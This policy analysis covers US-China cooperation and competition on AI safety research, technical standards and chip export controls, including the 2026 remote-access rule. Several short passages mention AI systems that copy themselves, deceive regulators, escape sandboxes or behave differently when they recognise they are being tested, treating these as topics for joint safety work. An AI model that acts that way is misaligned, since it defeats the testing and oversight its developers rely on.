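Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a safety method with side benefits. People compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well on those predictions. If people prefer a refusal when someone asks for help with a crime, the model learns to refuse. But it also learns to follow instructions and write clearly, which is much of what customers pay for. A state that taught a rival this method would therefore give it a better product as well as a safer one. Leading developers all know the method already, so this concern applies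 mainly to newer techniques.

Countries can share some AI safety methods without revealing secrets to each other. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, publishes Inspect, a software package for running evaluations. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect in 2025 to assess the risks of Chinese and foreign models.

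Methods for containing and monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) are harder to classify as an area for cooperation or conflict. They don't add to an agent's abilities, but they could speed up the use of agents, because a company or army that can supervise its agents reliably will trust them with more work. Locks on nuclear weapons had a similar effect by making it more acceptable for the United States to keep weapons at allied bases.

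The analogy's more basic weakness is that the United States had a working lock to offer in the early 1960s, while nobody yet has a dependable way to control very advanced AI. The two sides would often be sharing unfinished research, which by Ding's reasoning tends to require close contact between specialists. That contact would probably reveal less than it does in a weapons laboratory, because AI researchers publish a great deal and Americans can study open-weight Chinese models without visiting China. Work on unreleased frontier models would be much more sensitive, though.

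### Existing contacts between the two sides

Most of the cooperation so far is academic. Bucknall and colleagues counted the foreign co-authors of American researchers on AI safety papers, and found that China overtook Britain as the largest source in 2017 and kept that position. Most American AI safety papers, however, had no foreign co-authors. The series ends in 2022 because the data for the next two years were incomplete, so most of it predates the chip restrictions that Washington introduced that October. Co-authorship is also a rough measure of cooperation, because it shows that researchers worked together but not whether their results made AI safer.

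Governments have also supported joint assessments of the evidence. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned a series of scientific reviews, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Over 100 experts contributed to the latest one, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated members to an advisory panel, as did the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

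The United States backed the 2025 edition and commented on drafts of the next, but it declined to support the final version. Supporting it would have committed the country to very little, since the panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. It is unclear whether officials disliked the content or wanted less to do with international projects in general. The United States had recently left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement.

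The UN's scientific panel on AI has since published its first report, which informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The two series give diplomats a common account of the risks, which is useful when governments disagree about them. Neither requires a state to share anything from its laboratories.

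States work together more closely on testing in a group that includes the United States but not China. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the group would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", a word the Trump administration tends to avoid.

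The network completed its first guidance for outside testers in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), draw out a model's abilities and make results comparable. Alongside the guidance, the Canadian institute argued that testers should publish as much as they can about their methods but hold back sensitive details, such as datasets on weapons and hacking. Even testers in friendly countries would therefore withhold some of the material that Bucknall and colleagues consider hardest to share.

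China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that in the same period China has talked more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, even as it has invested heavily in the technology. CnAISDA is a network of existing universities and institutes, whereas the American and British institutes are government agencies. In October 2025 AI Frontiers reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget and existed mainly to speak for China abroad. It was not yet set up to do much testing itself, although some of its members were.

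CnAISDA has at least kept up its diplomacy. In July 2026 it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation, which Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance describes in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). More than 70 people, including members of delegations from the United States, Britain, Singapore and South Korea, attended and discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards. These are the right people for technical cooperation, but an evening's discussion involves far less than joint model testing.

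American restrictions make even discussions harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a founding member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, a measure meant to keep technology from China's armed forces. The listing bars American organisations from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. According to AI Frontiers, non-commercial contact remains legal, but the boundary is unclear on technical subjects, so many researchers will probably stay away to be safe. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* records that the academy was also closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so the listing has affected one of the main channels for talking about safety.

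The scientists at one of these track-two dialogues, held at Ditchley in Britain, called for coordinated global action on AI risks. At a later meeting in Beijing, they proposed red lines, including bans on AI systems that copy themselves autonomously or deceive regulators. It is difficult to show that such statements change policy. CnAISDA's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, which are similar to red lines, but Chinese officials may not have taken the idea from the dialogues.

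### Where official concerns overlap

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects that the American and Chinese governments could usefully discuss. They collected 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people. They then picked out 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI, and graded how far the two countries' views overlapped.

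The countries agreed strongly about the risks of unreliable systems and of users not knowing enough about how a system works. They also agreed strongly on using AI itself to improve safety, for example to spot cyberattacks, and on consulting a range of experts and companies. Agreement was moderate on the dangerous capabilities of models, on evaluations and on adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It was weak on privacy and on who should pay for harm.

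A moderate grade can conceal important differences in what countries test for. China and the United States both worry about AI and chemical weapons. A Chinese state-linked institute included hazardous chemicals in its tests under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, so testers check whether a model produces forbidden text. President Biden's executive order on AI directed American agencies to consider how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A model that only repeats a textbook might therefore fail the Chinese test but pass the American one. If the two governments compared results without first agreeing on what to measure, they could easily misunderstand each other.

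The study also reflects the situation in early 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive branch documents, and Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked, was an especially rich source. Siddiqui and colleagues see a good deal of continuity between administrations, but more in export controls and diplomacy than in attitudes to safety. The findings on unreliable systems will probably last longest because no government wants AI that doesn't work. Unfortunately, each country can mostly solve that problem alone. There is less overlap on the risks that most need cooperation, such as models that escape human control or help people make weapons, and the information involved is more sensitive.

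### Whether sharing mainly helps the side that is behind

The main strategic objection is that sharing safety research helps whichever side knows less. AI Frontiers considers Chinese work on AI safety far less mature than American work, so in an open exchange the United States would probably give more than it received. On this view, sharing would mostly shrink the American lead, because China could save years of effort, put its own researchers on other problems and use the results to make military systems more dependable.

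The utility formula from the discussion of relative gains helps to show when the objection succeeds. Suppose a safety method reduces the chance of a serious accident in the rival's AI by r. The accident would cost the sharing state h and the rival H, and the method also gives the rival a capability benefit of b. If the sharing state puts a weight of w on its rival's gains, it benefits from sharing when:

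r × h > w × (r × H + b)

Let r be one percentage point, and let the accident cost each country 500, so that each gains 5 from the lower risk. With invented values for the capability benefit, the results are:

| Kind of method | b | Sharing pays if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| Works like a simple lock | 0 | 1.0 |
| Makes AI somewhat more useful | 5 | 0.5 |
| Makes AI much more useful | 20 | 0.2 |

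A state can therefore be quite hostile to its rival and still benefit from sharing a pure safety method, but even mild rivalry may lead it to withhold a more useful one. The result also depends on how far the harm spreads. If the sharing state would lose only 100 from the accident, it benefits from sharing even the simple lock only when w is below 0.2. So the argument for sharing is much stronger for dangers that cross borders, such as an AI system that spreads through computer networks, than for a faulty hospital system in one country.

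The least certain number is r, because a rival with better safeguards might use AI more widely or take greater risks with it. The chance of an accident could then fall by less than expected, or even rise. This is a good reason to be careful with methods for supervising military AI. It is less of a concern with a warning that a particular safeguard fails, because such a warning is more likely to make a developer cautious.

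A common reply is that the leader can share methods with a small b and keep the rest, much as the United States explained its early locks but kept its warhead designs secret. The leader's advantage may also be smaller than the objection assumes. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), top Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores at the time of DeepSeek's September 2026 release, compared with about 15% earlier in the year. Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability, and the gap in safety research may well be wider. But if the models are nearly equal, a Chinese accident could be nearly as serious as an American one, and the United States has less of a lead to protect by withholding help.

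China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported on a discussion held that October at the Brookings Institution in Washington. One speaker, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, has negotiated with China. He thought arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that technical exchanges could improve safety without imposing binding limits on either side. He suggested discussing how to test for loss of control, how to build sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) that a model cannot escape, and how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The official dialogue may cover some of this, since US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it would include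 assessing advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

Models' ability to recognise when they are being tested looks like a particularly good first topic for cooperation. A developer whose model behaves well only during testing may release a dangerous system by mistake, and neither government gains much from such a mistake by its rival. The two sides could compare methods on open-weight models, without giving each other access to their most advanced systems. Sharing research on sandboxes would need more care, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could also help the other side break into similar systems.

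## Technical standards

Two laboratories can compare their results on a safety test only if both run it the same way, so they need a common standard. Other technical standards cover the data, software and management of AI companies. American, Chinese and European experts negotiate these standards in the same committees, even when their governments agree on little else. They can do this mainly because agreeing on a common standard is a different problem from agreeing to limit weapons.

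### Why nobody wants to leave an agreed standard

Suppose companies in state 1 already build to standard A and companies in state 2 build to standard B. Both states would gain if all the products worked together, but one of them would have to pay to redesign its products. In this table of invented payoffs, the first number in each cell is state 1's payoff and the second is state 2's.

| | State 2 uses A | State 2 uses B |
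|---|---|---|
| **State 1 uses A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **State 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Once both use A, state 2 would still prefer B. But if it switched alone, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0, so it stays with A and state 1 doesn't need inspectors. *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) calls such agreements self-enforcing, in the strict sense that a state loses immediately by leaving, whether or not anyone retaliates. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats gains at first and loses only if the other side responds.

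The contest is therefore over which standard to choose. This is the bargaining stage that Fearon describes, and the payoffs above show how long a patient state might hold out. Suppose state 2 rejects A for k rounds, gets nothing in the meantime, and then wins agreement on B. With d again as the value of a payoff one round later, waiting beats accepting A at once if:

2 × d^k > 1

State 2 would wait up to three rounds for its own standard at d = 0.8 and up to six at d = 0.9.

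The zeros the table assigns to disagreement are its most doubtful numbers, because a state with a large home market can do fairly well with its own standard. If disagreement were worth 1.2 to each side, state 2 would prefer a split to accepting A, and state 1 would have to offer it something extra, such as cheaper patent licences. Hostility can have the same effect. If state 2 subtracts w times its rival's gains from its own, agreement on A is worth 1 − 2w to it, which is negative once w exceeds 1/2. Large and hostile states may therefore never adopt a common standard, even though one is easy to keep once adopted.

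### Containers, the internet and mobile phones

Ships, cranes and lorries all over the world can handle the same containers because their makers follow common dimensions. Setting the container standards still involved some disagreement. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) reports that the international committee on containers published several options and let the market choose among them.

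The internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, spread in a similar way. Many governments backed a rival set of protocols in the 1980s, but TCP/IP already worked and network operators mostly kept using it.

Mobile phone standards were more divided. In the 1990s European countries settled on a standard called GSM, while several American operators chose CDMA, which the American company Qualcomm had developed. A phone made for one kind of network generally did not work on the other. For the next generation, China developed a third standard, TD-SCDMA, partly to reduce what it paid for foreign patents, and had its largest operator use it. The camps adopted a common standard only with the fourth generation. The split inconvenienced travellers and raised costs, but each camp had enough customers to sustain its own standard for years.

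Chinese and Western companies wrote a common 5G standard, although many people had expected a worse split. *How the West could win a technological 'shadow war' with China*, a 2020 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, had warned of two incompatible standards, one for the United States and perhaps parts of Europe and another for everyone else. The dispute moved to equipment, as the United States and several allies shut the Chinese manufacturer Huawei out of their networks. A shared AI standard would likewise leave governments free to ban each other's AI products.

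### How an AI standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private organisations in Geneva, publish most international product standards. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to the committees. The American member of ISO is a private non-profit body, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A government agency, the Standardisation Administration, represents China in both ISO and the IEC, as Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* explains.

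ISO and the IEC handle AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42, created in 2017. ISO lists ANSI as the subcommittee's secretariat, so an American body organises the work. The European Commission, the OECD and the WTO are among the outside organisations that can see its documents.

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in a rulebook that took effect in October:

1. A national body or other eligible party proposes a standard. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote have to approve, and in a large committee at least five of them have to supply experts.
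2. A working group of these experts writes a draft.
3. The committee comments on successive drafts until its chair finds a consensus. Unanimity isn't necessary, and an objector has a right to a hearing but no veto.
4. All national bodies get 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the committee makes technical changes after that, it usually holds a final vote under the same thresholds.

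Each country has one vote. If 32 participating members cast the only votes, a result of 23 to 9 would fail because nine is more than a quarter of the total. China or the United States would need eight partners to block a draft and many more to pass one. National votes can hide commercial influence. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) notes that a multinational company can pay for employees in several countries to take part, each as an expert for a different national body.

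The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also writes AI standards. Its members are governments, although companies can take part, and China's industry ministry represents the country there. Disputes between states therefore enter its work more easily.

Standards from all three organisations are voluntary, but trade law gives them extra weight. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. A regulation that follows such a standard and serves a recognised aim, such as safety, is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily unless a complaining country shows otherwise. A country that gets its own standard adopted internationally can therefore make it compulsory at home with less legal risk.

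The rule has large exceptions. A government may depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose, and the agreement lists national security as a legitimate purpose. The agreement covers products, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to an AI model that customers use as an online service.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The best-known SC 42 standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The standard requires them to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess their risks, and consider how their systems could affect individuals and society. They must then choose safeguards, compare them with a reference list in the standard, and justify anything they leave out. They must also audit themselves and correct any problems they find. An outside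 auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements.

The standard sets no limit on what a model may do. A company could follow it and still release a dangerous system, because the auditor checks how the company makes decisions, not whether those decisions are right. This makes the standard less useful for safety but much easier for rival states to accept.

Experts from many countries helped write ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. SC 42, the committee responsible for it, already had 31 participating members in December 2020, including China and the United States. China has since adopted the text as a national standard. Neither country had to reveal a model or let in a foreign official, since companies choose their own auditors.

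### Where standards become political

States can probably agree most easily on terminology. If American and Chinese engineers define "training data" differently, both lose time and neither gains a military advantage. Management standards also cause few political disputes, because each company decides much of their content itself.

Standards for facial recognition are more contentious. A specification for storing and comparing faces can help police search for a person across a whole city's cameras. *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* describes how Chinese companies proposed facial recognition rules at the ITU and Western governments organised against the proposals, officially to protect privacy and human rights. Commercial interests were also at stake, since a company whose design becomes the standard can sell its existing products more easily.

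The same companies proposed a new internet protocol called New IP. The British research firm OXIL warns that it would not have worked with the existing internet. In terms of the game, everyone would have had to abandon a standard they already shared, and most had little reason to.

Content rules are even harder to standardize. Under China's security requirements for generative AI, developers must screen for material that violates "core socialist values", and no wording of a shared rule could satisfy both Chinese censors and American courts. An international standard could at most describe how to test a filter and leave each country to decide what to block.

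A threshold for dangerous capability would set, for example, how much help a model may give with making a weapon before its developer has to add safeguards. Companies have set their own thresholds, but a binding international one would not enforce itself, because a developer that secretly ignored it could save money or release a model sooner while its rivals complied. States would need some way to check compliance, as they do in arms control. ISO's usual pace is also a problem. Sheehan and Feldgoise estimate that a standard takes from eighteen months to three years or longer, and several generations of frontier models may appear in that time.

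### Whether China manipulates standards bodies

American critics can cite some real abuses. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese participants at two meetings on telecoms standards had been instructed to vote for Huawei's proposal. Such instructions violate the rules of standards bodies. 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker* reports US officials' complaints that Chinese participants had packed votes, and notes that in 2018 China held eight of the 39 leadership posts in the ITU's 5G groups, more than any other country. The Heritage Foundation's *Countering China’s Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union* objects that Beijing has long worked to place its citizens in influential posts and has subsidised its companies' participation.

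China's leadership positions in ISO's technical groups rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, the third-largest share, according to the United States Studies Centre. But OECD countries still held 84% of these positions. China has fewer leadership posts than its patents and scientific papers would suggest, although state subsidies may inflate its patent numbers. ITIF's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023) adds that officials count participants and submissions because they are easy to count, and that such figures are a poor guide to influence.

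Sheehan and Feldgoise looked for direct evidence of misuse in 15 submissions that American industry groups and other private organisations had sent to the US government. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two others asserted that there was a problem. In private conversations, American standards professionals told them that manipulation was the exception and that Chinese participants usually followed the rules. Some Chinese proposals were good, and committees quickly dismissed the weak ones.

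Fifteen submissions are a small sample, and Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that some organisations may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington. But a study that Congress ordered, Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), had similar findings. According to the United States Studies Centre's summary, American companies considered the rules of ISO and the IEC robust and thought China's effective influence had risen very little, even though it had become more active.

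The ITU's standards arm is an exception. Chinese companies' share of annual contributions there rose from 4% in 2002 to 55% in 2021, according to research that the United States Studies Centre cites. Chinese subsidies reward companies for each proposal, and participants complain about the number of poor ones. Many Western companies have responded by leaving or by ignoring the results. This limits China's power to impose a standard on the world, but Sheehan and Feldgoise warn that the WTO rule could still let China get a domestic standard through the ITU and then use its "international" status to keep foreign products out of the Chinese market.

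The evidence favours the sceptics on ISO and the IEC, and partly supports the critics on the ITU. Most of it predates the generative AI boom, so it may understate how hard governments now push in AI committees.

American policy has also weakened American influence. After Washington put Huawei on its export blacklist in 2019, some US companies left working groups where Huawei was active because they feared that a technical discussion might count as an illegal export. The Commerce Department made an exception for some standards work with Huawei, but the Carnegie Endowment (2021) reported that ten of 15 organisations wanted it to cover all standards work with every blacklisted company. The department widened the exception in 2022. Sheehan and Feldgoise conclude that the United States should help more of its experts take part and leave the system intact, since expelling China would probably destroy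 it.

### American, Chinese and European standards in 2026

The shared system is still working. SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020 and 45 by April 2026, according to the catalogue in iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. Its parent committee met in Chengdu, China, in November 2025 and in São Paulo in May 2026. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed China, Russia and the United States among the 25 participating members at the São Paulo meeting.

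Governments use the standards in quite different ways. The United States mostly treats them as voluntary tools that industry should write. The federal government has taken a closer interest since 2023, when the Biden administration published a national strategy for standards in emerging technologies. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and complained of Chinese attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

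A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the EU's AI Act. A European committee, JTC 21, writes these standards. In November 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, was still encouraging more groups to join the work. The committee could not simply adopt the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, because it lets an organisation manage risks according to its own objectives, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of the people a product affects. JTC 21 therefore drafted a separate quality management standard for the Act.

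China, like the EU, writes some standards into regulation, but its government directs more of the process. A 2021 national plan called for 85% of Chinese standards to match international ones. Sheehan and Feldgoise consider this target unrealistic for the foreseeable future. The United States Studies Centre observes that it is also ambiguous, because China could reach it by adopting foreign standards or by getting its own accepted abroad.

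The three systems are converging on vocabulary and management but not on what the law should require of an AI product. They could still reduce the cost of their differences through mutual recognition, in which each side keeps its own rules but accepts the other's test results. The WTO agreement encourages this and requires authorities to protect foreign companies' confidential information to the same standard as domestic companies'. Mutual recognition depends on each government trusting the other's testers, which is plausible for the United States and Europe. Between the United States and China, it would probably have to begin with ordinary commercial products, where a misleading test result would do limited harm.

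## Chips, cloud computing and export controls

American and Chinese engineers can agree on how to describe an AI system, but the United States will not let its companies sell China their best AI chips. Hardware is the most contested area of AI, mainly because governments can withhold it most easily. Anyone can quickly copy a research paper or an open-weight model, but chips are physical objects that officials can count, and there are too few to meet demand. The companies that design the best chips, manufacture them and build the machines used to make them are in the United States and a few friendly countries.

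A chip sale can also help the buyer more than the seller, so relative gains are a bigger obstacle here than in safety research. Nvidia is paid once for a chip that its customer can use for years. The customer might use it to recommend videos or to train a military model, and an outsider cannot tell which. The United States therefore restricts powerful chips for almost all Chinese customers, including civilian ones. This is much like the blanket restrictions that Coe and Vaynman mention as a drastic option.

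Export controls don't need the consent of the country they target, but they do depend on cooperation from the other countries that make chips and chipmaking tools, and on compliance by the many companies that could make money by evading them.

### How the American controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It first assesses a chip's power using total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800.

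The first US rules, issued in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with versions for China that were nearly as powerful but had slower connections. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated how far developers could get by combining many weaker chips.

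BIS rewrote the test a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the condition on connection speed and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to the National Law Review, the density limit was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of smaller chips. Suppose a company replaces one chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres with three chips a third of the size. Each has a TPP of 1,600, but its density is still 6, just above the limit of 5.92 for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

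A company that wants to export a chip above the thresholds has to apply for a licence. BIS normally refuses applications under a "presumption of denial", but weighs each one individually under "case-by-case review". Switching between these policies can therefore open or close a market even if the thresholds stay the same.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods made abroad. If a factory in Taiwan uses American software or machines to make an advanced chip, the chip can need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American technology, so the rule lets the US government restrict sales of most of the world's supply. The US Bureau of Industry and Security used the rule against Huawei in 2020 and applied it to advanced chips for China in general in 2022.

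Other controls depend on the customer. The Entity List, for example, requires a licence for sales to particular organisations. A listed company can easily evade it by setting up a subsidiary with a new name. In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to the list, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

The United States restricts what China needs to make its own chips. The controls cover chipmaking machines, their parts and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that AI chips need. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also told chip factories to check their customers more carefully, after a chip that TSMC had made for another customer turned up in a Huawei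 AI processor. Factories must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise or its designer is on an approved list.

### From October 2022 to the H200 licences

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the October 2022 policy a landmark. The policy targeted a whole country's access to a technology, whereas earlier controls had mostly targeted particular companies or military uses. The 2023 and 2024 updates mainly closed gaps.

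The Biden administration went much further in its last days, issuing the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, and would have controlled exports of the weights of some closed models. Companies and several friendly governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

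The United States changed its policy on chip sales to China more than once in 2025. In April it began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2023 export-control thresholds, and that summer it allowed sales again. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

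BIS put this decision into law with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The rule moved chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

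The 50% cap in effect builds a concern for relative gains into the regulations, because China can get more chips only as American customers do. But it limits the number of chips, not how they are used. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the policy helps China build better frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and that the conditions are hard to enforce.

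The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they are located, need a licence for advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese company's application to buy H200s would therefore be reviewed more favourably for Shanghai than for Singapore, although the company could still rent the chips in Singapore.

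### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until that month, the controls covered the sale of chips but generally not the rental of access to them. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies used this gap. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia chips it could not buy.

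ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that China was renting foreign computing power equivalent to about one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, and that this would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

The immediate pressure for a rule came from the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024, but Treasury Secretary Bessent accused the department of acting late, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Export controls thus share a weakness with arms control agreements, in that a government may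 notice a violation well before it is willing to act.

BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed it to issue the rule. The rule's stated aim is to undermine the ability of Chinese and other companies "to train advanced SI models" on American chips (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It does this by controlling what the hardware is used for, so BIS did not have to declare every cloud service an export.

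Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia and Iran. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is located.

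Several provisions are meant to prevent evasion. Data centres that share work as a single system count together. The rule also applies if an operator bought its chips for permitted customers and later switches to Chinese customers. Putting the chips inside a foreign-made server does not exempt them, however small their share of its value.

The threshold is fairly low. This table shows how many chips it takes to reach 12 million TPP and whether those chips fall within the performance limits of the January rule. The figures are rounded from the manufacturers' published specifications.

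| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within January 2026 limits | Number to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Yes | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | 330 |

The rule also covers projects far smaller than training a frontier model, which takes many thousands of chips. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training, because the chips constantly exchange data, but less so for running a finished model.

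A second part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Washington sees a high risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media is exempt from the remote-access control. The rule also tightens the checks on chip factories and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements.

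The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". It is unclear how far BIS can enforce this against operators that obtained their chips lawfully. According to Morrison Foerster, some of the rule's claims about the legal status of past deals are open to challenge.

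Data centres inside the United States remain a gap in export controls because nobody exports the chips in them. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over foreign customers who use American hardware over the internet. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026), but it has not become law.

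### China's answers

China's strongest response has been to restrict exports of minerals for which it is the dominant supplier. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. When the United States tightened its chip controls in December 2024, China quickly restricted sales of critical minerals to American military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). In April 2025 China also restricted exports of seven rare earths, this time in response to American tariffs.

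In October 2025 China announced a much broader measure, modelled on the American approach. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to sell certain products abroad if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the products' value. Washington had recently extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The two governments then backed down together, with China suspending its measure for a year and BIS (2025) suspending the ownership rule until 9 November 2026. Minerals thus gave China enough leverage to get an American technology control suspended.

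China has discouraged its companies from buying American chips, even ones Washington allows. In the summer of 2025, regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in its H20 chip, and officials urged Chinese companies to avoid it. They later told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The policy protects Huawei's sales and reduces the damage a future American ban could do, but in the short term companies have to use worse chips.

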